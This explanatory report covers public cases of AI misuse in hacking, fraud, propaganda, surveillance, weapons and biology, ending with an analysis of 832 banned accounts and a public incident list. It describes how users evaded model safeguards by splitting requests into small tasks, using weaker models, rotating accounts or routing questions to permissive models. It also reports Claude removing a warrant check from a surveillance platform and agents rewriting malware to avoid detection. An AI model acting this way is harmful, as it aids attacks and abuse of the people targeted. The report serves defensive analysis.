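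Ars Technica also raised a stronger objection. If only a few of about 30 attacks succeeded, people using traditional methods might have done better. Nobody can tell, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. Klein estimates that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. If he is right, AI mainly saved labour, and a low success rate matters less to an attacker who spends only a few minutes on each step. But this is the company's own estimate, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, observed that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up.

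Critics also complained that the report was of little practical use to defenders because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for several cases, which partly answers this criticism.

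Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and would have expected them to use a private one. She speculated that they wanted attention. If other state groups do use private models, Anthropic will not see their activity.

### September 2026: a state spy, a student group and a hacktivist

The report that described the Yemen weapons cell also covered several cyber operations. Three of them involved very different actors.

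Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian espionage, consistent with public reporting that connects the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

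The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also checked whether security products could recognise its malicious software. If one did, the agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to detect an attacker's tools, and Anthropic warns that they could lose this advantage, "at least in theory". A person still made each targeting decision. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the group's method of reaching guests through hotel Wi-Fi, which gives the case some outside support.

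GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two were undergraduates in computing and communications. Anthropic describes them as members of a larger team, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes it sound as though they ran the operation alone. One already had some industry experience, having interned at a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

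The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had Claude look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product. Although the group had international targets, its operators reserved their hands-on work for victims inside China.

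GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen material included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. In one theft, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

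With Claude's help, the hacktivist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. They then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from older leaks, so that anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The whole campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. Anthropic says that one person built the search platform, which makes this case the most striking example of the three of what an individual can now do.

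### Autumn 2026: attack tools that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold in 2025, but a year later attackers could download one. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which a security tester breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user connects it to one and sets a target. Several agents then plan and carry out the work.

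The FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers had used it since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. They mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were cheap, capable and had no visible safeguards when users presented the work as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and modified versions were still circulating.

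In an October case involving the AI hacking tool ARTEX, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used stolen credentials from ConnectWise, an IT company, to try to get into its customers' systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that the figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Huntress, a security firm, identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

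| Operation | Organisations targeted | Known to be compromised |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| GTG-50029 | 42 | At least 14 |
| Storm-0940, ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | At least 9 |

Success rates can't be compared across these rows, because a "target" can be anything from one attempted sign-in to weeks of effort, and some victims may not know that anyone broke in. The rows do show that the number of targets is a poor measure of harm, and speed can be misleading too. In a separate part of its campaign, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess passwords in five days, and Microsoft saw none succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

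Three days after the FBI alert, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a new edition of its tracker. The most notable case was exploit_agent, a set of AI agents that Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. When the maker of a popular web application released a security patch, the agents worked out which flaw it fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. According to Help Net Security, Google considers this part of a wave of attacks that automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". In GTG-1002's campaign, by contrast, a person had to approve each move from searching to attacking.

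The server also held data stolen from victims, so exploit_agent was more than a demonstration. But a comment in its files described the work as a pilot, and a person still had to build the system. Google also warned that many attacks written by AI do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of broken attacks appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

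On 1 December, Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers were reading subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recovered command, and within 13 minutes they had planted remote-control tools on three more servers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that one of the attackers' web addresses led to a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, another AI penetration testing tool.

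Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. It inferred the AI's role partly from how quickly the attackers got around a blocked connection that nobody could have planned for, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* adds that Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions but has not confirmed that they involved the same tool or campaign.

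### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This combines the claim that AI replaces labour, so one person can do the work of a team, with the claim that it replaces skill, so a person can do work they do not know how to do.

The cases support the claim about labour well. The hacktivist handled 42 targets alone. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberInsider reports a similar case from Google, in which a criminal using AI agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details.

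There is less evidence on skill. GTG-20006 appears to be an experienced state group, GTG-1002 had the expertise to build a complicated scaffold, and the students in GTG-10007 were training for this kind of work. ShinyHunters was already carrying out major thefts. The hacktivist is the most likely to have been unskilled, but Anthropic doesn't describe this person's background. Inferring low skill from the person's dependence on Claude would also be circular, since an expert might delegate just as much.

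Anthropic says the quality of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. If so, investigators cannot use the attack to judge the attacker's skill either, and need to know something about the person. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also use a study of banned accounts to question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses.

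There is some direct evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for cyberattacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people with few technical skills had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and that this would previously have taken years of training. The FBI says ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

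But Cisco Talos' security researchers, who studied how attackers use AI, found in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps. Unskilled users could put together malicious programs that technically worked, but they lacked the expertise to take them further. Anthropic's report may give a different impression because these users are unlikely to appear in a collection of a provider's most notable cases.

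Attacks described as "sophisticated" do not necessarily use new techniques. According to Help Net Security, Google found that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen passwords and systems that nobody has updated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft reached the same conclusion about ARTEX. Anthropic also calls the attacks in its own report "familiar" but says that their economics have changed. The zero-days and the WordPress flaw are partial exceptions because the flaws were new, although hackers have always looked for such flaws.

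AI matters even when attackers use old methods, because attacks that take less effort can reach victims who were not worth targeting before, as Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018. Some researchers compare AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that they say did not make attacks much more severe. The comparison fits the techniques but fits adaptation less well, because a conventional toolkit would not normally diagnose an unexpected obstacle and build a way around it within minutes, as the attackers at the internet provider did.

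Google says that the new tools "trade stealth for velocity", and Microsoft found that repeated attempts and duplicated work at the internet provider left many traces. A spy who needs to stay hidden for a year may therefore gain less from today's automated tools than a thief who needs only three hours.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. AI lets competent attackers do much more, and it lets less skilled ones carry out some attacks they couldn't before. The evidence does not show that a beginner with a model can match an experienced state group. An AI's autonomy is also a poor measure of its danger, because a person directed every step in several of Anthropic's most serious cases.

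### Why the strongest models do not appear

All the attackers in the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest model classes. This is surprising at first because Mythos is very good at finding software flaws.

Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Limits on access may also have helped. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed. Timing is another possible reason, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the report covers activity only until August.

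Attackers may also have had little need for the best model. Using stolen passwords and exploiting outdated software do not require exceptional ability, and the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models among ARTEX users suggests that price and weak safeguards can matter more than capability.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse. A careful attacker could have used a stolen key and kept each request plausible, as others did with the company's weaker models. The absence of known cases is encouraging evidence about the safeguards, but it could also be due to restricted access, a short observation period or attackers being satisfied with less capable models.

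## Public reports of AI used for fraud, propaganda, surveillance, weapons and biology

Outside cybersecurity, usually no security firm examines the damage, so an AI company is often the only source on what a malicious user did with a model. Outsiders may never learn whether a victim paid, whether anyone believed a false story or whether a weapon worked.

### Fraud: a fake dating agency

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an invented dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They paid social media companies to show the advertisements to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the man wanted and sent him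 to the messaging app Telegram.

There, human workers and automated replies continued the flirtation and steered him to a fake dating site. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had sent as much as he could.

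The scammers used ChatGPT at nearly every stage, much of the time for ordinary office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. One user asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". It also wrote daily reports that listed each victim with an estimated "kill" value.

The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. It thinks the targeted advertising did much to attract victims, and no step in the scheme depended on AI. The model mainly helped people with no common language run the business together.

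Anthropic found a more automated operation in April 2026. A China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps, filled them with personas run by Claude, and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The same work would have taken about 350 people, each handling one message a minute for eight hours every day. The studio still recruited real people, who made up roughly a quarter of the profiles, because Claude could not appear on live video calls.

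Both cases fit an earlier judgement by OpenAI's investigators. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". The full report behind that summary, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found that scammers mostly wanted translations, messages and social media posts. A scam centre, probably in Myanmar, also used ChatGPT to help assign desks and dormitory places. The schemes were still familiar in August 2026, when OpenAI banned accounts in the Cambodian town of Poipet. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, the users ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

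OpenAI also estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This doesn't show that ChatGPT reduces fraud overall, because a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while a person who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves.

### Propaganda: a campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

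In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

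OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on several platforms, alongside memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The campaign attracted little attention. On one YouTube channel, no video had more than four views by late November.

ChatGPT therefore only did copy-editing for this campaign. It refused to provide a plan, but the operation went ahead anyway. The user also gave OpenAI useful information by pasting in reports that described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local computers.

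Investigators matched some of these claims to public evidence. For example, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm other claims, including that operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic.

By the user's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. But audience size is a poor measure of harassment, because a hostile message only has to reach its target. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely.

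A case in the same OpenAI report helps explain why some propaganda reaches more people. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but audience size explains that gap much better than the use of AI does.

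The most influential operation OpenAI has reported also relied mainly on people. In October 2026 the company described a Russian campaign that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the campaign five on a six-point scale of impact, the first campaign to receive that rating.

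In one part of the campaign, the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After Polish media picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often to produce fake material.

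These internal reports probably overstate the campaign's success, since operators have managers to impress. The operators sometimes asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for.

ChatGPT contributed more directly to an Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time. The operators used it to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists, and real outlets published nearly 100 of them. Anthropic found that Claude had been used to impersonate a real activist in a campaign that the company linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, more than most human impersonators would study, and then held live political conversations with his contacts.

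A provider may also have a stake in the debate it says foreigners are manipulating. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that spread claims about AI data centres raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, though it called the underlying debate legitimate. The claim about bills could still be true even though fake accounts spread it.

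### Surveillance: one consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In 2025, OpenAI found users with apparent links to the Chinese government who wanted help describing surveillance tools. One asked ChatGPT to write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build it.

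In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a user had built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360, using Claude for most of the engineering. The user was probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also recognises a person's voice across different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption and infers secret meetings.

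Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. The removal matters because, according to Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

Claude designed and wrote software but did not analyse the intercepted calls. The finished platform uses other models that run on its owner's computers, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not stop the surveillance. Anthropic does not report how many people the intelligence service has tracked with the platform.

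According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. But lower costs can let a government watch more people. AI can also make up for missing skills. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone working in Chinese, probably for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. This person knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception sounded convincing. Claude declined several of the most serious requests.

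### Sexual imagery: an obvious ability and a missing safeguard

In early 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Many of the targets were women, and some were children. Users could ask for this in a public reply to the victim's own post. The company tightened the restrictions after an international outcry.

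This misuse was foreseeable without a capability evaluation, because a tool that can change the clothes in a photograph can also remove them. Kapoor and colleagues had warned two years earlier that people were already using open image models to victimize others in this way. Those models took some effort to install and adapt, whereas a Grok user could write one sentence and the picture would appear in front of an audience.

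The request was also easy to recognise, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that blocking all nude images was justified despite the drawbacks for legitimate users, so the failure was in the decision about safeguards.

### Conventional weapons: a rocket in Yemen and a drone swarm in Russia

Besides the guided rocket that apparently failed its test, the weapons cell in northern Yemen was working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. It was also working on a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic did not name the group, but Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* infers from the details that it was the Houthis.

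Claude adapted existing autopilot software, wrote code to steer and stabilise the rocket, and ran flight simulations. It may have supplied scarce expertise, since few programmers know how to write guidance software and a sanctioned armed group can't easily recruit them openly.

However, Anthropic says that the people in its weapons-development cases already had experience with the hardware, and the Yemen cell knew enough to supervise several copies of Claude at once. The cell might have managed with another model or more time. It had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so it can continue part of the work after the ban.

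In the Russian case, a small team, probably freelancers, began work in May 2026 on a swarm of drones that would crash into their targets and explode. The team used Claude Code to write and test software for coordinating the drones, guiding them in the last moments of flight and finding enemy drone operators. They trained a separate image-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine to distinguish friend from enemy. They designed the drones so that a small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval.

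The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the swarm in combat. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not consider the team a state body. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic connected to the team had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

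When a user has a model write software, the provider has to notice the misuse while the work is still under way, because the finished program runs without the provider. Claude does not run Mali's surveillance platform, and it would not have been on board the drones. A ban works better against the dating apps, because their personas need a model for every reply.

### Biology: five research projects

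In the same report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It said it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

The best-known case began in May 2026 with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The application presented the applicants as civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and investigators then found that it came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and it also adjusted the platform to send sensitive biology questions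 to other companies' more permissive models.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that their help with data analysis, study design and ideas was mostly clerical and gave the researcher limited uplift.

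A third researcher got more help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, using it to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block this, because the application focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve what makes a virus dangerous.

The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One was the atlas of venom molecules described earlier. In the other, a researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

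Anthropic calls the people involved "working scientists" and does not claim that they intended harm. It also says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The five cases therefore do not establish that anyone used the models for a harmful purpose. They do show that scientists doing sensitive research want these models enough to get around restrictions. Because Anthropic withheld so much, outside biologists cannot judge how worrying the projects were. Its caution is understandable, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them.

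### Saved labour and scarce expertise

AI mostly saves labour for fraudsters and propagandists. They already know how to deceive people and could hire translators and writers, so the harm tends to grow with the amount of work they automate. Defenders are familiar with this kind of problem, and measures such as blocking payments or removing fake accounts still help.

Weapons and biology raise the harder question of whether a model supplies expertise that a project could not otherwise get. A provider's records may not show this, because a team that cannot write guidance software could make much the same requests as a team that can and only wants to save a few weeks.

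None of the published cases settles this. The biologists were professionals with access to laboratories, so they probably needed basic expertise less than almost any other user, and their cases provide little evidence about what a novice could do. The grant application on poxviruses is ambiguous because an expert may have asked Claude for the hypothesis and experimental design to save time. The work also reached only the proposal stage.

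The distinction between labour and expertise is not sharp. The consultant in Mali may have been a capable programmer who lacked only a team, but someone who can't afford a team may find its labour as hard to get as rare knowledge. The spy who knew no Arabic could have hired an interpreter, but an interpreter might have refused or told others. A model can therefore matter even when the skill it supplies is common, if people with that skill would not want to help.

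### Why harmless-looking requests are hard to judge

OpenAI says a meaningful share of malicious activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on context, such as translating a text or creating a website. An investigator who sees enough of these requests can sometimes tell their purpose. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which any company might want. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for his or her director that openly described how to get around European export controls.

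Users can hide the purpose of their requests. An Iranian hacker asked Claude for tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the hacker divided the work into small web-development tasks. In the dating apps, Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and no single conversation showed how the studio made its money.

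A provider can't just block anything that looks slightly suspicious, because it could turn away far more honest customers than malicious ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 customers who ask for help with a supplier email is a smuggler, and that smugglers hide their location ten times as often as other customers. The chance that a customer who hides their location is a smuggler is then only about one in 1,000, so blocking all such customers would turn away roughly a thousand honest ones for every smuggler. It would take four independent clues of that strength to raise the chance to about one in two.

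OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately. Malicious users respond by making the patterns harder to see. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The poxvirus application came from an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history mixed their work together. The platform that served virologists used an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of the content.

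Even a complete record of dual-use research may not reveal how the results would be used. An investigator could read the whole bird flu project and still not know whether its results would help detect a natural pandemic early or help someone start one. Descriptions of the research can also mislead. The grant application for the mosquito-borne virus project was about gains of function, but research papers from the project, later edited with Claude, emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions. Klein told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way", and that Anthropic did not know whether the military institute meant to turn the virus into a weapon.

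Secrecy is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it seems, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use research, so a classifier can't block all the harmful work without also blocking useful science. The company wants to consider who users are and where they work, and to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. These checks should help with anonymous accounts and resellers, but less with a programme like Biopreparat, whose unwitting scientists would probably have passed them.

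## What counts of misuse across many cases show

Companies tend to publish unusual cases, so case reports are poor evidence of what most malicious users do with AI. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking, and a new public website began listing every published attack in which hackers reportedly used AI. Both give a broader picture than individual cases, but neither is a random sample.

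### What 832 banned accounts did

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger number banned in that period because Anthropic had enough detail to classify what the users had done. An account banned after one suspicious request would probably not have qualified.

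The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how hackers behave. The catalogue separates tactics, an attacker's goals at each stage, from techniques, the ways to achieve them. For example, stealing login details is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is one technique for doing it. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

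Most of the accounts were used to prepare attacks. The users of 560 accounts (67%) had Claude help with malicious software, and the users of about 65% had it disguise code or files from security programs. The users of only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. These figures count what people used Claude for, so they may include malware that never reached a victim.

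Over the year, use shifted slightly towards the later stages of an attack. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% from the first half to the second, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

### Adding up a risk score

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The score has three components, shown here for an invented user who writes working malware but has no known victims.

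| Component | What raises it | Maximum | Invented malware writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection | 35 | 28 |
| Vulnerability | A model able to enable the harm, an interface that allows automation | 35 | 25 |
| Impact | Actual or potential consequences | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 53 |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any essential ingredient is missing. But it would give the malware writer a score of zero, and Anthropic wants to notice such a person before there is a victim. Guru and colleagues also describe a beginner who accidentally produces a program that can break into computers and spread by itself. The beginner would also score zero, because they mean no harm, even though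 the model has produced something dangerous.

The disadvantage of adding scores is that the total does not predict harm. Guru and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concerning a case is. An account that scores 60 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 30, and two accounts can reach the same total for different reasons.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, scored 100, which requires full marks on all three components. But it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. GTG-1002 had Claude carry out one step after another, decide what to probe next and use stolen keys to move through a victim's cloud systems. A list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker combined them, and ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so a person who typed every command would have had the same ATT&CK profile.

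This result does not independently confirm that the score works. Anthropic published the score seven months after it exposed the campaign, so it already knew how serious the case was. A better test would be to score accounts early and see which ones later caused harm.

### Are attackers becoming more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes the evidence only as "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

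The rise was mainly from low risk to medium. Verizon, the American telecoms company, used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, in its annual report on data breaches. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), less than 1% of those accounts, or seven at most, were high or critical risk.

Better detection could produce the same rise without any change in what attackers do. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk attackers use Claude in both halves of a year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the medium-risk ones, so a third of its sample is medium risk. In the second half, it gets better at detecting medium-risk attackers and catches 250 of them, but still catches 200 low-risk ones. The medium-risk share of its sample rises to 56%.

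Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. As evidence of a real change, they point out that more users were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. This evidence is reasonable, but it comes from the same accounts and could have the same bias. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, so a repeat of the study would probably find more of them even if their number had not changed.

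The researchers also say that more people are using AI for hacking, but a sample of accounts chosen for their detail can't establish this. An account doesn't always represent one person, because some users rotate through many accounts and some resellers share one account among many customers.

### Does skill still matter?

Technical skill is part of the threat component, so it would automatically correlate with the total score. To avoid this, Guru and colleagues compared skill with only the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). Claude also helped the least skilled users with nearly as many techniques as the most skilled, an average of about 16 compared with 20.

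Anthropic concludes that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how much AI helps them. But Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools. An expert who gives short orders could look like a beginner, and such mistakes would weaken the measured correlation between skill and help from AI. The most skilled attackers may also be missing from the sample because they avoided detection.

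The score also does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what each user could have done without Claude. An expert and a beginner might both score 50, even if the expert saved a month of work and the beginner got a program that never ran. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with Cisco Talos's finding that skilled attackers gain the most from AI.

### A public list of attacks

Anthropic's data covers only its own models, but *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website at hackingincidents.ai, collects published reports about any model. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he built the site to find out how much attackers really use AI. He says the site has missed some cases and got others wrong, and he invites corrections.

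By 17 November 2026 the list had 289 entries, and most were recent:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, two and a half times as many as 2025. The list defines hacking broadly, including scams with cloned voices and faked video calls.

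Each entry has a grade for how strong the evidence of AI use is. "Confirmed" means the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. "Strong" means a credible security firm or agency has inferred it, for example from the style of the code. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence and claims by the attackers. There were 146 confirmed cases, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

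The grades cover only whether the attacker used AI. A confirmed case may have done little damage, and the AI may have played only a small part in it. Confirmation also does not require a second source. The site found only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289 entries.

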